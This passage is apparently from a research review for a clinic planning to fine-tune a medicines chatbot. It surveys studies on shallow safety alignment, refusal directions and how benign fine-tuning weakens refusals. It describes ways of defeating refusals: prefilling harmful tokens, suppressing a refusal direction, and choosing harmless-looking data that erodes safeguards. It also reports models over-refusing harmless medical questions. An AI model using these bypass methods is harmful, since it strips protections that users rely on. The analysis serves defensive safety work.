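*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same decline in KL divergence between the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 further on. The later figure is still well above zero, so safety training and the other assistant training did alter later tokens. But much of that change may have little to do with safety. The tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the aligned one were mostly punctuation,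 formatting and common words. Learning to write neat bullet points also makes a model diverge from its base version, and KL divergence does not distinguish this kind of change from a change in how cautious the model is.

### Why training stops at the opening

Safety training gives a model little practice in stopping partway through a harmful answer. This is partly because people who write refusals by hand for supervised fine-tuning don't think to begin with half a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning adds little practice because the model trains on its own answers, and once nearly all of those start with a refusal, the developer's scoring has few harmful openings left to penalise.

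Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the effect to the way a language model learns. Autoregressive consistency is their name for a model's tendency to carry on in the direction that the text has already taken. Stated exactly, a base model has this property on a set of texts if, for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which it always predicts the next token with near certainty:

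p_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₜ) > 1 − ε  for every t > t_c

Ordinary writing depends on this tendency, which keeps an answer on its subject and in its style. It also means that a model has little left to learn from the end of a refusal. The formula that turns scores into probabilities implies that, at temperature 1, each training example pushes the correct token's score upwards with a strength of

∂ log p / ∂z = 1 − p

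where z is the score and p the probability that the model already gives to that token. Say the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of an answer. The push is then 0.95. Once the answer reads "Sorry, I can't help with", the model might give "that" a probability of 0.95, and the push is only 0.05, nineteen times weaker. Training on a complete refusal therefore works mainly on its first few words, although the developer supplied all of them.

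Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives one token a probability close to 1 at every position after t_c, supervised fine-tuning and DPO change the model very little at those positions. This holds over many training steps if the steps are small enough, so the finished model stays close to the base model except near the start of the answer.

Real models don't meet the theorem's condition. The researchers measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each successive token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. As expected, the averages rose sharply after the first few positions, but they levelled off at around 0.5. At that probability, the push in the toy calculation is still 0.5, about half its strength at the opening. The proof also requires a certain quantity to stay below 2ε. At a probability of 0.5, ε must be at least 0.5, which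 makes the limit at least 1. Since the quantity is below 1 for any model, the theorem, taken literally, guarantees nothing in this case.

The researchers acknowledge the gap and say their measurements are evidence for a softer version of the property. They argue that a probability of 0.5 is high when several wordings would do equally well. An average of 0.5 can also come from a mixture of nearly certain tokens and open choices. Their account plausibly explains a tendency, and the toy calculation shows why we should expect it, but they haven't proved that it must happen in models like Llama.

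Bach and colleagues offer a rival account, which attributes the pattern to position itself. An early token influences every later prediction, so the weights that govern it receive a training signal from many parts of the loss, whereas a late token contributes only its own signal. On this account, the signal weakens along the answer even when a late token is surprising, while on Lyu and colleagues' account a surprising token should produce a strong signal at any position. Training a model on answers that take an unexpected turn late on could distinguish the two. Qi and colleagues had already tried something similar as a remedy, and a few hundred examples were enough to change the model's behaviour well past the opening of its answers. This result fits Lyu and colleagues' explanation, based on predictability, somewhat better, though the two effects could easily operate together.

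### Abilities that remain underneath

If safety training changes little beyond the opening of a response, the network should still have the abilities needed to produce a harmful answer. Some researchers have looked for these abilities directly in models simple enough to analyse part by part.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small networks whose abilities they knew exactly, because they had either built those abilities in or taught them with artificial data. One network could count how often one letter, say a, occurs in a string, and the researchers fine-tuned it to count another, say b. If every training string contains exactly two more b's than a's, the network can learn to count b's, or it can keep counting a's and add two. Both methods give the right answer for a string with three a's and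 five b's, but for a string with three a's and nine b's, the second method gives five instead of nine.

Fine-tuning generally left the networks' old abilities in place and added a small step on top, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is the added step, the fine-tuned network computes g(f(x)). Simple classifiers could still read the old ability's results from the network's internal states, even though the ability seemed to be gone from its outputs. The ability often returned when the researchers removed a few weights or neurons, or when they briefly trained the network on a task for which it was useful. They found supporting evidence in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They warn that a builder could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model on a task that seems unrelated to safety.

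Counting letters is a long way from refusing to explain how to poison somebody. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, came closer with GPT2-medium, a small early language model that readily produces abuse. Each of its 24 layers contains a block with 4,096 pairs of vectors, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The block compares the model's current internal state x with every key and adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match:

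output = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here σ is a fixed function that determines how strongly a match counts. Some of the values raise the probability of insults and obscenities. To find them, the researchers trained a classifier on more than half a million labelled online comments and looked for values that pointed in the direction the classifier had learned for toxicity. Subtracting one of these values from the model's internal state as it generated text reduced the text's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

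Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and the score fell to 0.208. Training left all the model's weights almost unchanged, including the toxic values, but the model used those values less often. Tiny shifts across all the layers had added up to an offset in x, which made x match the toxic keys less closely and so reduced the mᵢ that multiply the toxic values. The researchers confirmed this by reactivating the toxic values, which brought the toxic behaviour back.

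In both studies, training bypassed an old ability without deleting it, but the location of the change differed. Jain and colleagues' wrappers were often confined to a few neurons, while the offset in GPT2-medium was spread over the whole network. "Shallow" therefore refers to positions in the answer, not to a removable layer at one end of the model. A change confined to the first few tokens may involve every weight in the model.

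### Is there a single switch for refusal?

A third group, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), looked for refusal itself in chat models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they compared a model's average internal state on harmful instructions with its average on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of internal states. When the researchers suppressed this direction as a model ran, the model largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. They concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal in each chat model they examined.

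If one direction can turn refusal on and off while the model otherwise keeps working, the ability to answer harmful requests must have survived safety training. That conclusion still stands, but later researchers have corrected the claim that there is just one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal, according to the review of earlier research in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) separates eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, and because the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer to one another than to the rest.

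In practice, though, the researchers got the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones whichever of the eleven directions they strengthened or weakened. They explain this with a shared core of internal features that produces any kind of refusal, plus features specific to each category that affect how the refusal sounds. Arditi and colleagues may therefore have found a real common control and mistaken it for the whole mechanism. The shared trade-off suggests that if a clinic adjusted a model's internal states to make it firmer about self-harm, the model could also refuse to discuss paracetamol.

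Refusing a harmful request is distinct from recognising that it is harmful. *Minionese* describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in models' internal states, the first at the end of the user's instruction and the second a few tokens later. When a model was misled into answering a harmful request, its internal states could still represent the request as harmful. Laubrock found a similar gap in base models, whose internal states contained the right information about true and false statements even though their answers didn't reflect it.

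### What a model still registers halfway through

The gap between recognising and refusing harmful content also appears in the middle of an answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) had open models from several families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss, continue answers that were already harmful. Refusals nearly disappeared, and on one test set just 25 harmful tokens were enough to cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%.

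The researchers then looked for signs of harm in the models' internal states. Chat software places a short marker before each of the assistant's turns, and safety training has taught the model to begin refusals immediately after it. They inserted this marker again partway through an answer and trained a simple classifier on the internal states at that point. The classifier distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy across the model families. A classifier that used the internal states at the most recent ordinary word did noticeably worse. In the example they plotted, the separation at the marker became clearer as the answer went on, presumably because there was more harmful text.

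A classifier can extract information that a network never uses, so this alone would not prove much about behaviour. But Zhang and colleagues also let the models continue writing from the inserted marker. After 500 tokens of harmful text, most of the well-aligned models then refused over 95% of the time. Without the marker, the unmodified Gemma-2-9B, for example, refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time, depending on the test set. Most of the well-aligned models could therefore act on the information, but nothing in ordinary generation prompted them to do so.

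The method doesn't change the model's weights, and a clinic that runs its own open model could in principle add it as a check during generation. The classifier version worked even in a DeepSeek model whose own refusals were unreliable. In the researchers' tests, it detected close to 100% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged very few harmless ones. However, the long harmful answers came from a different model that the researchers had trained to misbehave, so the tests don't show how well the signal works on harmful text that a model drifts into by itself.

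### Training that reaches later tokens

The obvious remedy is to train the model to stop and refuse after it has begun a harmful answer, which it was never trained to do. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples containing refusals. In half, the refusal came at the start, as usual, and in the other half it followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on a mixture of these examples and ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, which were included to keep it helpful.

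After retraining, the model's KL divergence from the base model rose at later token positions, as the researchers had hoped. When the first five tokens of an answer were already harmful, the original model went on to produce a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases and the retrained model in 2.8%. With 40 harmful tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. The retrained model lost little general helpfulness, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model, down from 51.8%. It still gave harmful answers to 18.4% of HEx-PHI requests with adversarial text added, about half the original model's rate.

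Later tests suggest that the benefit depends closely on the training. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways, then tested each version with 25 tokens of harmful text placed either at the start of an answer or partway through a refusal.

| Further training | Harmful answers, harmful text at the start | Harmful answers, harmful text partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% |
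| Refusals after a harmful start | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| Refusals after harmful text at any point | 6.5% | 2.7% |

Teaching the model to recover from a harmful start helped much less when the harmful text came later. The third method chose the hardest of 32 places in each refusal and trained the model to recover from there. It did best on the kind of test it had trained for, and about as well as the second method on the other. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, but in Gemma-2-9B the third method did clearly worse than the second when the harmful text came at the start. All methods also became less effective as the harmful passage grew. With 100 harmful tokens at the start, Llama-2 still gave harmful answers about 21% of the time after either of the deeper kinds of training. Zhang and colleagues saw the same weakening in a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with Qi and colleagues' method. After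 500 harmful tokens, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, far more often than the ordinary version but still not reliably.

Bach and colleagues' method lowers the probability, at every position, of tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned model does. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued from a harmful opening of four tokens, using the method during generation reduced harmful continuations from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most ability tests changed by a point or two, although the score on a test of recognising toxic text fell from 53.3 to 48.6. Because this method requires running two models at once, they also trained the same preference into the weights of several Llama and Qwen models. They report that this made adversarial prompts 48% to 98% less successful.

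Better preference data may help too. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that many labels in two widely used collections of paired answers were misleading for safety training. In one collection, a judge model rated 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe, since "preferred" had only meant the less bad of the two. In the other, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because people had rejected them for being unhelpful. The researchers discarded the misleading pairs and trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with DPO in stages, from easy pairs to hard ones. On unfamiliar test sets, the rate of harmful answers was on average 13.6 percentage points lower than with standard DPO on the same cleaned data. The researchers also report that the safety training reached beyond the first few tokens.

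That last experiment started with models that had been through safety training and then had their refusals removed. They may have kept enough of that training to make relearning easier. So the experiment shows that staged training can rebuild refusals well, but a developer starting from a fresh base model might see a different gain.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they reply. This might make their safety less dependent on the opening words of the reply, because the model can analyse the request before it starts to answer.

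Reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent unsafe answers. Latif and colleagues saw unsafe answers become more frequent when they switched on the thinking mode of a small Qwen3 model. Zhang and colleagues included two kinds of reasoning model in their tests, gpt-oss and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and both largely stopped refusing once harmful text was in place. Their procedure may exaggerate the failure somewhat, because they searched only the next 50 tokens for standard refusal phrases and would have missed a model that reasoned for longer before refusing.

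Developers can, however, train a model to use its reasoning for a safety decision. In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a label ("comply" or "refuse"), then its reply. The researchers built each training conversation from either a harmful or a harmless request, and during reinforcement learning an automatic rule rewarded the model if its label fitted the conversation. They tested the trained model on conversations in which a harmful aim emerges over several messages.

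| Model and version | Safe answers | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, told to assess first | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to assess first | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to assess first | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
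| Qwen3-8B, trained to assess first | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Instructions alone made the models somewhat safer, and training made them much safer. But the trained models also refused more than half of the requests in XSB, a set of harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous. A patient who asks how many tablets would be too many is making this kind of request. The trained models were also less safe against skilled people than the averages suggest. In conversations written by human testers, they gave safe answers only 58.5% and 75.2% of the time.

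Ma and colleagues also measured the KL divergence and found that the effect of training was again concentrated near the beginning, in the short assessment and the label. When they forced the label to "refuse", the reply was safe every time, even in models they had not yet trained. The safety training was still shallow, but the rest of the answer now depended on an explicit judgement about the request instead of a stock phrase, which is better provided the judgement is right. The models had 8 billion parameters and wrote a brief assessment in a fixed format, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about large models that reason at length.

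### What "shallow" means for large models

Outside researchers can't repeat Qi and colleagues' central measurement on the leading commercial models. Computing the divergence at each token requires probabilities from both the aligned model and its base version, and companies that keep their weights private don't release the base version. Outsiders can only test how such a model continues an answer that has started badly. Zhang and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025 and has since replaced. They describe it as deeply aligned, but after 100 tokens of harmful text it refused less than a quarter of the time. When they prompted it to reconsider partway, using the same marker that worked on the open models, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. At least one large commercial model therefore behaved similarly to the small ones, though it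 failed later in the answer. Its successors may have had better training, and a behavioural test can't show whether the cause inside the model was the same.

A model with "shallow" alignment can still refuse reliably in normal use. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard example, gave no harmful answers to the 330 plain requests. Its refusals can fail when something disturbs the opening of the answer, such as an adversarial prompt, an unlucky random draw or further training. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the probabilities of the first few tokens most, so a builder may be able to protect refusals by limiting how far fine-tuning can move those probabilities.

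The evidence is thinnest for the answers that matter most to a clinic. Researchers have studied shallow alignment almost entirely with requests that a model should refuse from the first word. A patient's question about a missed dose deserves an answer, but the reply may start sensibly and later recommend a double dose. A refusal phrase would not help, and the model would have to be careful throughout the answer. Methods that train a model to break off a harmful answer might carry over to such cases, but their training examples were blatantly harmful requests, which are very different from a patient's question.

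## Fine-tuning on domain data: when refusals weaken and when they hold

The clinic plans to fine-tune the model on the pharmacists' answers, which are all harmless but could still weaken its refusals. Since 2023, researchers have measured how fine-tuning on such data affects the safety of many models. Some models lost most of their refusals, others lost hardly any, and a few became safer.

### The first measurements

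Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed that harmless data can make an aligned model less safe. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass through public datasets that builders used to make models more helpful. Alpaca contains 52,000 everyday instructions with answers written by an older OpenAI model. Dolly is a similar collection, and LLaVA-Instruct consists of conversations about images. The researchers then gave each model harmful requests from 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5.

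After training on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Dolly raised the rates from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. With LLaVA-Instruct, which the researchers tried only on the Llama model, the rate went from 0% to 18.8%. (The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

Fine-tuning weakened refusals most for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, in both models and with every dataset. The developers' safety training may have covered those categories less thoroughly, or the pretraining text may have contained more material on them. The researchers had used the officially recommended settings for Llama 2, and the harmfulness rate generally rose more when they let each training step change the weights further or computed each step from fewer examples.

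Both models are now long out of date, and even after fine-tuning they gave fully harmful answers to only a minority of the requests. The result mattered because a builder could weaken a model's refusals with data that no content check would reject.

### Medical models and their parents

Alpaca and Dolly cover many topics, so they are a poor stand-in for a clinic's data. Comparing existing medical models with the general models they were built from comes closer to a clinic's situation. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 14 such pairs. Each model controlled a robot in a simulated patient room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another patient's medicine. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles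 of medical ethics.

In seven of the 14 pairs, the medical model broke the principles less often than its general counterpart. On average its violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference well within what chance would produce (p = 0.451). But the average conceals a split between families of models:

| Medical models | Built on | Violations compared with the general counterpart |
|---|---|---|
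| UltraMedical | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Fewer |
| Meditron3 | Llama 3.1 | More |
| OpenBioLLM | Llama 3 | More |
| Aloe | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | More |
| MedGemma, 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3 | More |
| MedGemma, 27 billion parameters | Gemma 3 | Fewer |

Developers built both a safer model family and several less safe ones on Llama 3 and 3.1. The parent model therefore didn't fully determine safety, and something in each developer's data or training must have mattered. It isn't possible to tell what from this comparison, because the developers differed in nearly everything they did.

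It may also understate how many refusals are lost, because a model that already carries out most harmful robot instructions has few refusals left to lose. Llama models broke the principles in 80.7% of cases on average, and all 17 did so in more than 60%. The same models might refuse far more often in chat, the setting used for their safety training.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in a setting closer to a chatbot's, using three-turn Japanese conversations in which the user tries to draw the model into unsafe answers. Two medical models, II-Medical-8B and II-Medical-32B-Preview, were fine-tuned from Qwen3 models of the same sizes. The smaller one scored 4.50 for safety against its parent's 5.60, and the larger one 4.85 against 6.40 (higher is safer). The larger model lost more, both in points and in proportion, but was still safer than the smaller one. The researchers take this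 as a sign that the fine-tuning itself reduced safety, whatever the model's size.

A medical model can also become less safe without any change in its refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version, and the fine-tuned version did worse on every safety-related measure. On one measure, which used 40 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's demographic group, the fine-tuned model's judgements were biased in 13 pairs and the original's in six. The researchers suggest that medical training text can concentrate the biases already in clinical records. But with so few pairs, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in nine if the two models were equally biased.

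So a clinic downloading a ready-made medical model can't assume that it is either safer or less safe than a general one. The clinic would have to test it against the general model it was fine-tuned from.

### The same data in different models

Comparing finished products can't isolate the cause, because each developer used different data, but two experiments controlled the data. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, used low-rank adapters to adapt three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters to healthcare, law and finance. The healthcare data were 9,502 medical exam questions and questions about research abstracts, and law and finance had 15,000 examples each. Each adapted model then received 200 harmful requests, and every answer without a recognised refusal phrase counted as a failure.

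One of the three, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning, so the test could reveal nothing about it. The other two became somewhat worse in every domain. Gemma-2 2B had the largest increase, from 1.5% to 11.8% after healthcare training, but hardly changed after legal training. (An earlier version of the paper reported a collapse of refusals in the legal version of Llama 3.2 1B, but the scoring program had overlooked refusals typed with curly apostrophes.)

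Paramkusham also tested whether the models repeated common misconceptions. Gemma-2 2B's truthfulness score fell from 0.531 to 0.462 after healthcare training, while Llama 3.2 1B's rose slightly after training on law or finance. For a medicines chatbot, a drop in truthfulness may matter as much as the lost refusals, and a builder who tested only refusals would miss it.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three larger models on the same 10,000 Alpaca examples, each with low-rank adapters and three passes through the data. They used Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, to judge the models' answers. The share judged harmful rose from around 10% to more than 60% for both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 12.75% to 23.75% for Llama 3 8B.

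| Study | Model | Fine-tuning data | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, Zeng and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| *DataShield* | Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.75% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.75% |
| | Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% |
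| Paramkusham | Gemma-2 2B | Healthcare | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| | Gemma-2 2B | Law | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| | Gemma-2 2B | Finance | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | Healthcare | 8.5% | 13.3% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | Law | 8.5% | 10.2% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | Finance | 8.5% | 11.2% |

The three studies used different requests and different definitions of failure, so the rates can only be compared within a study.

Llama 3's harmful answers nearly doubled on the test in the table and rose from 3.5% to 21.5% on another, HarmBench, so *DataShield* is generous in describing the change as no obvious drop in safety. Nor was Llama 3 a safe choice in general. After training on Dolly, all three models gave harmful answers to almost 80% of the requests, so a model can evidently withstand one harmless dataset and not another. Some of the Dolly figures for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are identical to the last digit across different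 methods, which looks like a copying mistake, so the exact values may be unreliable.

Paramkusham's domain data did far less damage than Alpaca, possibly because much of it called for a short answer with one correct solution, such as the letter of an exam option or a clause from a contract. Alpaca and Dolly train a model to respond to all kinds of open requests. *DataShield* indirectly supports this explanation, since the most damaging examples within Alpaca and Dolly tended to be open-ended questions with long answers. The clinic's data resemble those examples more than they resemble exam questions.

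### Forgetting

To see how a harmless example can affect a refusal, consider one training step. The builder computes the loss ℓ(z) on an example z and moves the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces it. That direction is the negative of the gradient, ∇ℓ(z), and the learning rate, η, sets the distance. The step also changes the loss on every other example z′, approximately by

ℓ(z′) before − ℓ(z′) after ≈ η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

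Learning z makes z′ more likely if their gradients point in similar directions and less likely if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a model had only two weights, and the gradients were (3, 1) for an answer about missed doses and (−1, 2) for a refusal. Their dot product is −3 + 2 = −1, so with a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on the answer raises the loss on the refusal by about 0.01. One step has little effect, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the builder's loss counts only the domain data, so nothing in it corrects the growing loss on refusals.

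Neural networks tend to lose old behaviour as they learn something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on school mathematics, sentiment classification or programming, and it treats the lost refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) gives the same explanation and notes that other researchers have reported such losses in biomedicine, finance and law.

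If forgetting were the main cause, more training should do more damage, but the evidence conflicts. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), harmful answers became steadily more common as training on mathematics or code continued, while accuracy on the task kept improving. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that extra passes through Alpaca didn't always raise the harmfulness rate. They thought an overtrained model might have become worse at answering anything, including harmful requests.

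Forgetting also doesn't explain why a model loses its refusals first and keeps its grammar and general knowledge. One reason is that safety training mostly affects the opening words of an answer. Another is that pretraining uses far more data than safety training, so further training tends to pull a model back towards its behaviour before safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews this second explanation under the name "elasticity". On that view, the clinic's model would become more like the base model from which the downloaded assistant was built.

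### Similarity between data sets

A second group of explanations concerns what the domain data resemble. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that if a model's safety training examples resemble the data later used for fine-tuning, its refusals rest on a narrow range of text that fine-tuning then overwrites. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers did the assistant and safety training themselves, starting from the base version of Llama-2-7B. For each planned fine-tuning dataset, they trained three versions of the model, using the 5,000 safety examples most similar to it, the 5,000 least similar, or 5,000 chosen at random. They measured similarity by comparing the internal states that the examples produced in a model.

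They then fine-tuned on Alpaca and on SAMSum, a collection of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries.

| Safety examples | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the fine-tuning data | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| Random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| Least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |

The order is as predicted, but the differences are small compared with the overall rise of around 30 points or more. With only 1,000 safety examples, the order did not hold for Alpaca, where the random selection did worst. The quantity of safety data seems to have mattered at least as much, since a model trained on all of the roughly 7,700 available examples reached only 32.3% after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

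Hsiung and colleagues emphasise a gap of up to 10.33 percentage points, found in a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on SAMSum (80.33% against 70.00%). But the versions with the most similar safety data were already less safe before fine-tuning, by about six points on average, so most of the gap may not reflect how well the refusals survived. Similarity to the safety data is at best a minor factor, and a clinic that can't see the developer's safety data couldn't use it.

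Harmless examples that resemble harmful data have much larger effects. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) asked whether some harmless examples cause most of the damage. They used the approximation above, with z as a harmless example and z′ as a harmful answer, to estimate how much learning z would encourage z′. In a separate method, they compared the model's internal states for harmless and harmful examples. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless examples at a time, tested it on 520 harmful requests and averaged the results of five runs. GPT-3.5 scored the answers.

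The original model gave no harmful answers. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, it gave harmful answers to 13.0% of the requests. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose internal states most resembled those of harmful examples, the rate was 71.0%, slightly higher than the 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. After training on all of Alpaca, which has hundreds of times as many examples, the rate was 34.6%.

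This is strong evidence that the number of training steps is not the most important factor. It is less clear whether the most important factor is resemblance to harmful data. When the researchers used the gradient method to rank examples by harmful answers alone, the ranking failed. For Dolly, the 100 examples ranked most dangerous led to 4.9% harmful answers, while the 100 ranked safest led to 47.9%. The ranking worked only after the researchers also accounted for how far each example pushed the model away from refusals. With that correction, the Alpaca examples ranked safest led to 3.8% harmful answers.

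The dangerous examples had no alarming content. Many were lists, bullet points or mathematics, and even randomly chosen mathematics problems did more damage than random examples from mixed datasets. Hsiung and colleagues grouped Alpaca's examples by similarity and fine-tuned the same model on 100 examples from a group of list questions. These did even more damage than the 100 examples that most resembled harmful ones. A clinic's answers could well share this format, since pharmacists often list side effects and dosing rules in bullet points. Filters for abusive or dangerous text would miss both the examples and the clinic's answers.

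### Training a model to answer what it would have refused

The failed ranking suggests that a training example may be harmful because of what it teaches a model to stop doing. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea. A harmful example teaches the model to answer a request it would have refused. A harmless example can do the same if the model would have wrongly refused the request it contains. This becomes a problem only if the model also starts answering requests it should refuse.

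Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakens refusals beyond the training requests only under two conditions. First, the model's original behaviour must differ greatly from the training answers, which means it must tend to refuse the training requests at the start. Second, those requests must have no superficial feature that the model can use as a shortcut for deciding when to answer. If there is such a feature, the model can learn a narrow exception and keep refusing other requests.

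Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on several sets of harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. Before training, the model refused two of the sets at similar rates, 91% and 94%, but only one of them offered a shortcut. After training, the model failed to refuse 5% of standard harmful requests with the shortcut and 69% without it. Removing the shortcut was not enough by itself to weaken refusals this much. After training on another set without a shortcut, which the model had originally refused only 33% of the time, it failed to refuse 11% of the harmful requests.

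Each of these figures comes from a single training run with one random seed, so only the large differences are informative. The researchers also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a failure, even if it would not help anyone do harm. In their main experiment, though, they used three models, three sets of harmful requests and a judge model that scored how harmful the answers were, and harmful answers again became more common. The effect grew with the share of such examples in the training data, and adding ordinary harmless examples reduced it only partly.

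*DataShield* provides independent support by measuring the internal states of Llama 3 8B along two directions, one for whether a request is harmful and one for whether the model is about to comply. After benign fine-tuning, the model's states still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but its tendency to comply rose sharply. This matches the earlier finding that recognising harm and refusing are separate. It also makes "forgetting" a slightly misleading name, because the model could still recognise a harmful request.

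This account doesn't cover every case. Alpaca should contain few examples of the kind Wang and colleagues describe, because an aligned model would answer most of its instructions anyway. Yet it did severe damage to Qwen2.5. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary benign data did comparatively modest damage in their own tests. They add that such datasets are not perfectly benign, since moderation software flags some of the examples. Probably several causes operate at once. Thousands of examples that all begin with an answer raise the general tendency to comply, and examples that overturn a refusal raise it faster.

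### The clinic's questions about overdoses

The clinic's data probably include such examples. Patients ask what happens if they take a double dose of painkillers, whether they can drink alcohol with a sleeping tablet, or how many tablets are dangerous for a child. Pharmacists answer these questions every day, but a cautious general model may refuse some of them.

Such questions could meet both of Wang and colleagues' conditions. Patients word them in many different ways, so the model has no obvious shortcut for telling them apart from other sensitive requests. The size of the gap depends on the downloaded model, and the clinic can measure it before training by putting all its training questions to the model and counting the refusals. Suppose it has 3,000 questions, 90 of them about overdoses or dangerous combinations, and the model refuses 40 of those 90. Then 1.3% of the training data would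 teach the model to answer questions it had refused. Nobody has published a threshold at which this becomes dangerous, and 1.3% is much less than in the experiments. But if the model refused several hundred of the questions, the clinic would have good reason to expect its other refusals to weaken.

Leaving out the refused questions would reduce the risk, but the chatbot would go on refusing to help a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets, and preventing such refusals is one of the main reasons for fine-tuning it. How the pharmacists answer may also matter. Instead of simply complying, a good reply to such a question often begins by asking how much the patient has taken and when, or by giving the number of the poison centre. Wang and colleagues' training answers were ordinary helpful responses, so their experiments don't show whether careful replies would weaken refusals less than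 direct ones.

### Can it happen by accident?

In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) distinguish general instruction data, such as Alpaca, from task-specific data. They argue that people who fine-tune on a specific task with good intentions are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. A task like classifying complaints or answering exam questions has a narrow range of outputs, so it gives the model little practice in complying with open-ended requests.

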